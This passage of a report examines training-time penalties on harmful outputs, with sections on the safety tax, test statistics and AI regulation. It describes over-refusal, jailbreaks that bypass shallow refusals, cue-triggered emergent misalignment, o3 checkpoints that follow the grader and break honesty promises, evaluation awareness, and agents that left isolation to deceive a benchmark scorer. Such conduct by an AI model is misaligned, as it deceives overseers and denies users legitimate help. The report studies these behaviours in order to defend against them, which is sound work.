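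### Is the tax inherent?

Most of the loss in reasoning seems to come from how the model was trained. Using the same model and DirectRefusal examples, Xie and colleagues cut the loss from 39 points to 9 by having the model reword the text. They also found that 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that s1.1-7B could already refuse and needed little new training. A developer who sees a loss of 20 or 30 points should change the data or the training method before concluding that safety requires such a large loss.

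Some conflict between safety and capability probably remains even with a good method. When Niu and colleagues used more general questions to define what the safety update could not change, capability improved but safety got worse, because the update was more constrained.

Over-refusal is harder to avoid. Better judgement can prevent refusals caused by misreading a request, and the result from Beam's larger teacher suggests that more capable models misread fewer requests. But even good judgement can't distinguish a harmless user from a dangerous one who sends the same message. Safe completions help by giving both users a general answer, though the harmless user still gets less detail.

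The evidence comes mostly from open models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 models, the loss from ThinkSafe shrank from 7.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.7 at 8 billion, which is encouraging for larger models. But s1.1-32B, which is four times the size of the largest of these, lost 31 points with a cruder method, so size alone does not prevent large losses. Most of the tests also consist of short questions with one right answer, so they would not detect an agent that gives up halfway through a long software project because one file mentions malware.

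Large developers publish few comparisons that would show how safety training affects capability and over-refusal in current models. OpenAI's controlled experiment with safe completions compared two kinds of safety training, and Reflection AI compared Beam with its teachers. Neither included a version of the finished model without safety training. Developers normally save copies of a model at each stage, so they could run the same capability and over-refusal tests on the copies from before and after safety training, with little expense beyond the tests themselves.

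## Testing whether the behaviour is gone

The usual way to test a penalty is to send the model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. A low count is evidence about requests of that kind, but it doesn't show that the tendency is gone. The model may still write harmful text once someone gets past its refusals, may misbehave in contexts the test left out, or may behave well only because it expects a grader to reward that.

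### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

After *n* trials with no failures, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. SafeDPO's perfect result on the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest therefore shows only that its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 1.5%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim then needs about 47,000 trials.

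These numbers hold only if the grader is perfect. If it catches only 80% of harmful replies, the test needs 37,500 trials instead of 30,000. If it also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, people will have to read dozens of false alarms before they can call the test clean.

Repeated sampling can also make a test look bigger than it is. A developer could reach 30,000 trials by drawing 100 replies to each of 300 prompts, which gives a tight bound on the rate of harmful replies to those 300 prompts. But if one prompt in 1,000 reliably sets off a harmful reply, a random set of 300 will miss every such prompt 74% of the time. When estimating the share of prompts that set off harmful replies, *n* is 300 and the bound is 1%.

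The bound also applies only to the kind of situation the developer sampled. Suppose a model never fails on ordinary requests but fails on 20% of those that contain a particular cue. A test made up of ordinary requests will find no failures, however large it is. Sampling from real traffic helps if the cue is fairly common. If one request in 1,000 contains it, a sample of 30,000 would include about 30 requests with the cue and produce about six failures. If only one in a million does, the sample would probably include none. Past traffic also can't represent a tool the developer connects next month, or a user deliberately looking for the cue.

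The developer has to work out how the penalty might have failed and test for that, because more trials of the same kind don't solve this problem.

### When the change is shallow

As described earlier, a penalty can stop a model from beginning a harmful reply without removing its ability to write one. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for the parameters behind that ability. They collected harmful replies from models whose refusals they had bypassed, then scored each parameter by

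$$I = W \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where *W* is the parameter's value and *L* is the loss on the harmful reply. Setting the parameter to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*. For example, a parameter of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful reply less likely. The researchers removed the parameters with the most negative scores, but spared any that were important for ordinary tasks.

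The researchers needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Removing them sharply reduced harmful replies under a range of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals, in three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models often refused even when the researchers wrote the opening of a harmful reply for them. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models tended to produce incoherent text.

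The same parameters seem to help produce very different kinds of harmful output. Removing the parameters identified using examples of malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about money.

The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so the parameters seem to matter more for writing harmful text than for understanding it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to write it, though some of the replies had the form of a harmful answer without usable content. Although the intervention affected more than refusal, it left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

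Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of capabilities that safety training leaves unmodified, but their results suggest that training does somewhat more than add a gate. The mechanism behind harmful writing remained in safety-trained models, but it was easier to remove without damaging other abilities than in their pretrained versions. In one series of checkpoints, from OLMo-3-7B, this separation from other abilities depended mostly on refusal until preference training with DPO, when it extended beyond refusal. The researchers admit that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general.

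To test for a shallow change, a developer has to get past the refusal and look at what the model writes. The developer can supply the first words of a harmful reply, disable refusal inside the model, or fine-tune a copy on a few harmful examples and record how many it takes to bring the behaviour back. That number is more useful than a pass or fail, particularly for an open-weight model. The grader should score how specific and usable the reply is, as Orgad and colleagues' grader did, because a model can stop refusing without giving real help. Repeating the ordinary tests after harmless fine-tuning is also worthwhile, because doing so exposed differences between the models in *Safety Pretraining* that earlier tests had missed.

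A model that passes these tests may still misbehave in other ways. Orgad and colleagues removed the parameters for harmful replies, but this did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on one narrow fault. Emergent misalignment seems to depend on a different small set of parameters.

### When the change depends on context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad training data with harmless data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which an instruction during training presents the bad behaviour as expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with each remedy and asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, first without and then with a cue from the bad training data in the prompt.

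One experiment used recipes written so that only the fish dishes contained poison. Others used code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers, which included dangerous advice, deception and extreme political views.

| Model and training data | Cue in the test | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
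| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note about teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Tests were most misleading when the training data included harmless examples. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o looked well behaved on the standard questions. When it had to put its answers in a Python string, a quarter of them were misaligned, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

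Later training on harmless examples came much closer to removing the behaviour. With the cue, the rate was 0.41%, or about ten of the 2,400 answers from three training runs, and the researchers report that the rate without the cue was a tenth of that. A developer would probably welcome this result, but the standard test, which omits the cue, would still have missed most of the remaining problem.

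The cues that brought back the unwanted behaviour were hardest to predict after inoculation prompting. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described the model as a malicious assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers when instructed to be truth-seeking or honest, while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the one used in training. Some also did so when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

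Two changes made inoculation safer. The first was training the model on its own replies instead of another model's. When GPT-4.1 was trained this way to give false trivia answers, misaligned answers under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and there were none under similar or opposite instructions. This change helped Qwen3-32B much less. The second was adding written reasoning to the training data, which cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

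All of these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning on data chosen for being bad, so a developer can infer little from the rates about a production model. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an earlier reinforcement learning study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which is closer to ordinary practice. After safety training on chats, models that had learned to cheat for reward no longer showed misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where they worked as agents. A developer who penalises harmful replies in conversations therefore can't assume that the effect will carry over when the model works with tools and files.

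A developer can test for this failure by asking the same questions in several contexts and comparing the rates of harmful answers. Some contexts should come from the uses the developer expects, such as long agent tasks. Others should borrow the topics, formats and instructions of any harmful examples in the training data. The developer can choose these more easily than an outside auditor or regulator, who is unlikely to guess that Python strings matter.

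Testers should also report the results for each context separately, because an average can hide a problem that appears in only one of them. Averages also hid odd patterns in Dubiński and colleagues' data. On some questions, the rate of misaligned answers with the cue peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, then fell as the share rose further.

### When the model follows its grader

A model that tells the truth because it expects a grader to reward honesty gives the same answers as an honest model for as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. In the study's terms, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that those beliefs guide its behaviour.

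The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could finish the work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

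$$\text{gap} = \Pr(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards completion}) - \Pr(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

A model that ignored its grader and followed the leadership's wishes would have a negative gap.

They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second, a gap of 16 points. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

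The trend was similar in 14 tests of coding style, where neither choice is morally better. As training went on, the checkpoints on average increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

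These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. It may also not hold for other models. In a blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model family, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason to measure reward-seeking in each model instead of assuming it.

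Reinforcement learning can spread a habit that nobody chose to reward if the habit goes along with high scores. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts involve thinking about what the grader wants, and these earn an average reward of 0.8, against 0.6 for the rest. If each round of training scaled the share of each kind in proportion to its average reward, the odds of the habit would rise by a third each round, and it would go from 1% to half of all attempts in 16 rounds. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also tend to make higher-scoring habits more common.

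Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for such training pressures. Its method, trait selection decomposition, measures which parts of training make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. A developer who knew which part of training was spreading a harmful trait could change that part instead of penalising the trait after it appeared.

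*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post with a much simpler model, suggests why varied training might favour reward-seeking. A model practises a trick that works in only one training environment just in that environment, whereas thinking about the grader can help in all of them. In the simulations, a habit that was very rare at the start could still come to dominate if there were enough different environments. This assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, so this is a hypothesis to test. If it is right, adding more kinds of training task, a standard way to break a model of a bad shortcut, could strengthen reward-seeking.

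A model penalised for harmful outputs may learn which outputs the grader penalises in a given setting and keep its other tendencies. Højmark and colleagues did not test requests for weapons or abuse, so it is unknown how much of a model's harmlessness depends on its beliefs about graders. Their method could test this, but it requires two extra fine-tuning runs for every comparison.

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers is easier but less reliable. In the cases researchers examined, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests. Checking the models' written reasoning isn't sufficient either. In targeted tests, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions were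 aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

### Keeping some tests out of training

Training against a detector can also teach a model to misbehave in ways the detector misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). The detector's own score is then the least trustworthy measure of whether the penalty worked. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and found the same weakness, that a safety metric can improve while the property it is meant to measure remains uncertain.

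Developers should therefore set some tests aside before training begins, with prompts and a grader separate from those used in training. The second grader may miss the same failures as the first, as it did in the coding-agent experiments, so people should also label a sample of the replies. The tests should include those described above, such as ones where the opening of the reply is already written and agent tasks that look nothing like the safety data.

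Keeping a test out of training also means not using it to choose between models. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that all give harmful replies 1% of the time, and tests each on 200 prompts. Each checkpoint has a 13% chance of giving no harmful replies in its test, so the chance that at least one gives none is about 94%. If the developer releases that checkpoint and reports its score, the 3/*n* rule no longer applies. The developer can use one test to choose the penalty weight and the checkpoint, but needs a fresh one for the final measurement.

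The developer should also decide in advance how many attempts an attacker gets. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting this number with every result. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

If the model fails a test that the developer had set aside, adding the failures to the training data may well be the right fix. The developer then has to write a new test to find out whether the fix worked, because the model has been trained on failures from the old one.

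## What laws now require of developers

Most of the main AI laws in the European Union, China and the United States require developers to address certain risks but let them choose how. None requires every large developer to train its models against harmful outputs. China comes closest, through a national standard that is formally only a recommendation.

### Four kinds of duty

A law can try to reduce harmful outputs in four ways. A method duty requires developers to use a particular technique, such as fine-tuning every model on refusals. A result duty requires an outcome, such as harmful replies to no more than 1% of test prompts, and lets developers choose how to achieve it. A risk duty requires developers to identify and reduce the dangers their own models pose, by means they choose. A disclosure duty requires developers only to publish or report what they do.

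A developer that does no safety training and relies entirely on an output filter would break a method duty that calls for refusal training. It could meet a result duty if inspectors test the filtered service rather than the underlying model. Under a risk duty, the filter would have to be adequate for the danger, which is doubtful if anyone can download the model and run it without the filter. The developer could meet a disclosure duty by admitting that it does no safety training.

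Most laws combine several of these duties, so a developer has to look at the wording of each provision.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across society. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations falls into this category. Article 55 requires providers to test these models (including with adversarial attacks), assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are mainly about managing risk, and the article does not mention data filtering or refusals.

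These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice gives providers a voluntary way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, commits signatories to safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Two of its eight examples, filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, are training-time penalties. Others include filtering outputs and limiting who can use the model. Signatories can choose among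 these examples or use other measures.

The Act binds every provider of such a model, including those that don't sign the code and so aren't bound by it. Those providers must show the Commission that they comply with the Act by other adequate means.

The code does not prescribe a method, but its robustness standard rules out some methods in practice. Refusal training is hard to call robust against fine-tuning attacks if a few dozen examples can undo it. The code also requires signatories to consider how they release a model, so an output filter should count for little if anyone can download the parameters. For an open-weight model with dangerous knowledge, the developer's only options may be to filter the pretraining data or not release the parameters.

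Under another commitment, signatories have to give independent evaluators access to the most capable released version of a model and to the matching version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. Comparing the two would help evaluators judge whether a penalty works, because they could estimate both the reduction in harmful outputs and the safety tax. Signatories also have to tell the AI Office which topics the model should refuse.

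The code also imposes something close to a duty to achieve a result, since signatories may proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. But they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves. They must justify these criteria and leave a safety margin, partly in case someone gets around the safeguards.

### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain systems that produce sexual images, video or audio. The ban, added by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate material of identifiable people who have not consented to it. It applies to systems of any size.

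A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market that is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it by marketing a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse. Someone who uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

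The ban requires providers to prevent the prohibited output, but they do not have to build that prevention into the model. The article mentions training only as one factor that can make the output foreseeable. Recital 12 of the official reasoning that accompanies the law, as reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists data cleaning and refusal training among the measures providers "could" use, along with prompt guardrails, output filters and systems for detecting abuse. A recital is not binding on its own, but courts and authorities use it to interpret the law.

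This is best described as a duty to achieve a result, with no numerical threshold. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A provider that gets no prohibited images in 3,000 independent attempts could use the 3/*n* rule to claim a failure rate below 0.1%, but neither the article nor the recital specifies whether that would be enough.

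The company behind a website that generates images could probably comply with good filters alone. Compliance is harder for the provider of an open-weight image model, because users can remove a filter and the provider has to expect foreseeable ways around its safeguards. Whether the provider complies then depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If a user could restore the prohibited ability with a short, cheap round of fine-tuning, a provider might call that significant and a regulator might disagree. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is consulting on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

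The same image can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person shown agreed to it, so a harm score based on the image alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A developer can train the model to refuse to produce any realistic nude images of identifiable people, or check consent outside the model. Under the recital, systems intended for such images are expected to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Child sexual abuse material has no consent exception, so a penalty on the output itself suits that part of the ban better.

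The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the lower amount applies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €70 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €140,000. Many nudification apps could come from small companies, which the fine may deter less than being forced off the market.

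### China's rules and the safety of raw outputs

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since 15 August 2023 to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. They set no computing threshold, and they exempt research that does not reach the public.

Article 14 of China's generative AI measures comes closest of any provision in these laws to requiring a specific training method. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, report it, and correct the problem through "measures such as model optimization training". This wording allows other corrections, and the duty begins only after the content has appeared. A stricter draft from April 2023 would have required providers to use such training within three months to stop the content from recurring. The final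 text dropped this requirement, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key takeaways from China’s finalized generative artificial intelligence measures* (2023).

Article 4 applies earlier and requires developers to take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data and optimise models. It does not specify a technique. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Penalties mostly come from other Chinese laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue warnings or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious.

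A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), adds much more detail. It has been in force since 1 November 2025 and makes the safety of a model's outputs "one of the primary evaluation indicators" during training. It suggests that developers build a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs and use it to improve the model, or fine-tune the model on data labelled for safety. Either method would count as a training-time penalty, but the standard presents them as examples.

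Its data rules are firmer. Developers must filter all training data for "illegal and unhealthy" information and may not use a source if such information makes up more than 5% of its content. If monitoring later finds a safety problem, they must improve the model through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other methods. At least one person must approve each safety label used in training.

The standard also defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any further processing. Its limit on unsafe outputs applies to this content, so a developer apparently cannot meet the limit by adding an output filter and must change what the model writes. This will usually mean safety training, although a carefully written system prompt might help.

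An appendix gives reference tests with these minimum samples and limits.

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model outputs | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
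| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Neither the AI Act nor the US state laws have an equivalent of the last limit, a maximum for over-refusal, even though a developer can reduce harmful outputs by making a model refuse too much. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing every question on a sensitive subject. Beam's results in Reflection AI's own test would fail to meet both refusal limits, but the comparison is rough because the Chinese test uses different questions, which may be easier.

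The 90% minimum for acceptable outputs is fairly loose. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would still pass a test of 1,000 questions about one time in six. The minimum also applies to all 31 types of risk combined. In the smallest permitted bank, with 2,000 questions, a type may have only 50, so a model could give unacceptable answers to every question on three such types and still pass if it did well on the rest. This minimum would be far too weak for a harm as serious as help with a biological weapon.

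The Chinese standard's list of risks reflects the state's priorities. It includes subversion of state power, damage to the national image, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and violations of privacy. It covers the promotion of terrorism and violence but has no separate entry for help with biological or chemical weapons. A model could meet the standard and still pose the dangers that most worry European and American lawmakers, and training it to comply would also suppress some political speech.

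Tech Jacks Solutions classes this standard as recommended, not mandatory, in its guide to Chinese AI standards. The standard may still matter in practice, because its stated purpose includes supporting the registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion. Assessors who follow the appendix would check the training records for evidence of safety optimisation, so developers have a reason to carry it out. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so intensely.

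### Disclosure in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of "frontier" models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

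These developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report before they deploy a new model. In Illinois, they also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws.

| State | In force | Maximum civil penalty | Independent audits |
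|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not required |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Every year |

None of the three laws prescribes a training method. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. A developer could rely on filters alone if it said so in its framework and could defend the choice.

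The state laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious crime carried out by a model without human supervision, or a model escaping control. Developers penalise racist abuse, bad advice about self-harm and election disinformation in training, but the state laws give them no particular reason to, because these harms would not normally qualify.

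A training-time penalty can still become legally relevant if a developer promises to use one. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, except for statements made in good faith, and California can also fine a developer for not following its own framework. A developer whose framework promises to remove biological weapons protocols from the pretraining data could therefore be fined in California if it doesn't. Developers could try to reduce this risk by promising something vaguer, such as "appropriate mitigations", but whether that works will depend on how much detail regulators demand. The Carnegie report treats this as an open question in California.

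The Illinois audits have a similar weakness. They check whether a company complies with its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the refusal training it described without judging whether the training was good enough. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it was removed during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

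The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, a $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue, while the maximum for breaking the AI Act's duties on systemic risk is 3%. A developer that wants to protect its reputation may care more about the contents of an audit or incident report than about the fine.

### Federal policy and truthful outputs

A US executive order from July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It doesn't cover models that developers sell to other customers. An agency can end the contract of a supplier that doesn't comply and charge the supplier for removing the model.

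A penalty for offensive content could conflict with this order if it taught a model to distort facts to avoid giving offence. A refusal to explain how to make a bomb is much less likely to conflict with it. The difference matters to developers because the research on classifiers shows that a penalty meant for abuse can also suppress harmless statements about the groups targeted by that abuse. Testing for factual accuracy on sensitive subjects would be sensible even without the order.

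The other order, from December 2025, targets state laws. Among other things, it directs the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. Its example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the order claims could force models to give false answers. This objection applies less to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require safety plans and reports but don't dictate what a model may output.

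An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the states have kept legislating. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June 2026, Congress had stalled and state lawmakers had moved from broad rules, including ones on bias, to narrower ones. Illinois enacted its law in July. In September, Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted that Congress still had not passed a comprehensive framework.

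All three state laws let developers meet certain state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. Illinois accepts such a standard only if it also requires independent audits at least as rigorous as those Illinois requires.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a federal law and shown a draft to members of Congress, according to a Politico report summarised in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then seek a federal court order to halt the model's release or use.

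The reported terms do not require developers to use any particular method. They set the same thresholds as the state laws (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but their conditions are stricter. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and it would have to be "imminent" as well as foreseeable. The word "imminent" could make a large difference. If evaluators found that a model stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, they might well call the risk material but would find it harder to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

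The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. This would rule out the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also override some state requirements on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluations, and would stop other federal agencies from using the same framework to suspend a model.

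### Which training projects the thresholds cover

The EU threshold of $10^{25}$ operations is ten times lower than the American one. A common rule of thumb for estimating the computing used in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, like Beam, would need about $7\times10^{25}$ operations if it used every parameter for every token. That is above the EU threshold and below the American one. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, the figure would be about $7\times10^{24}$, below both thresholds, although the model would be just as large to download.

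The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. When the code came out in 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on capability. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how lawmakers in general face the same difficulty, because a definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models and one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones.

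The American revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a well-funded start-up could train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations before earning $500 million a year. It would then avoid the heavier duties even if its model were as capable as a large company's.

Most experiments on training-time penalties used models far below either threshold. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, which by the same formula took roughly $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations each, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold. A regulator who wanted to prescribe one of these methods for the largest projects would have little public evidence of how it performs at that scale.

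## Whether large training projects should be required to use penalties

None of these laws requires every large developer to train its models against harmful outputs, but a legislature could add such a rule. People have mostly argued about related questions, such as outside evaluators, disclosure and open-weight models. Several of the arguments for and against this rule are therefore reconstructions, and the others concern slightly different rules.

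### What the rule would require

A precise version of the requirement would be roughly that anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of computing operations must use a training-time penalty that makes the model less likely to produce the outputs on a published list of harms. Using an output filter would not meet the requirement.

In symbols, the developer has to make sure that

$$\Pr_{\pi}(H) < \Pr_{\pi'}(H)$$

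where *H* is the set of listed outputs, π is the trained model, and π′ is the model that the same training would have produced without the penalty. Developers don't normally train π′, so an inspector would have to estimate its behaviour from a copy saved before safety training began. If the penalty started with the pretraining data, no such copy exists.

The inequality also sets no minimum size for the effect. In the earlier example about car theft, a penalty weight of 0.01 lowers the probability of harmful help from 80.6% to 80.3%, which satisfies the rule but provides almost no protection. A workable law would need either a minimum reduction or a maximum rate of harmful outputs. A law with a maximum rate would mainly regulate results, whatever training method it specified.

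### Arguments for a common rule

The main economic argument for the rule is El and Zou's point that other people bear most of the harm when a developer saves money on safety. Suppose a penalty would cost $20 million in labelling, computing and lost sales, and would prevent $100 million of expected harm. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, it would gain $10 million overall by skipping the penalty, and other people would bear the remaining $90 million of harm.

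The July attack on Hugging Face harmed an outsider that had no say in how OpenAI trained its agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. But the economic argument doesn't favour training-time penalties in particular, because it supports any rule that makes developers bear the cost of harm, including liability.

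A second argument, also a reconstruction, is that a common rule would remove the advantage of not using penalties. Leading executives have argued for common rules on other safety measures. In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for federal regulation the same month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither is known to have asked for compulsory penalties.

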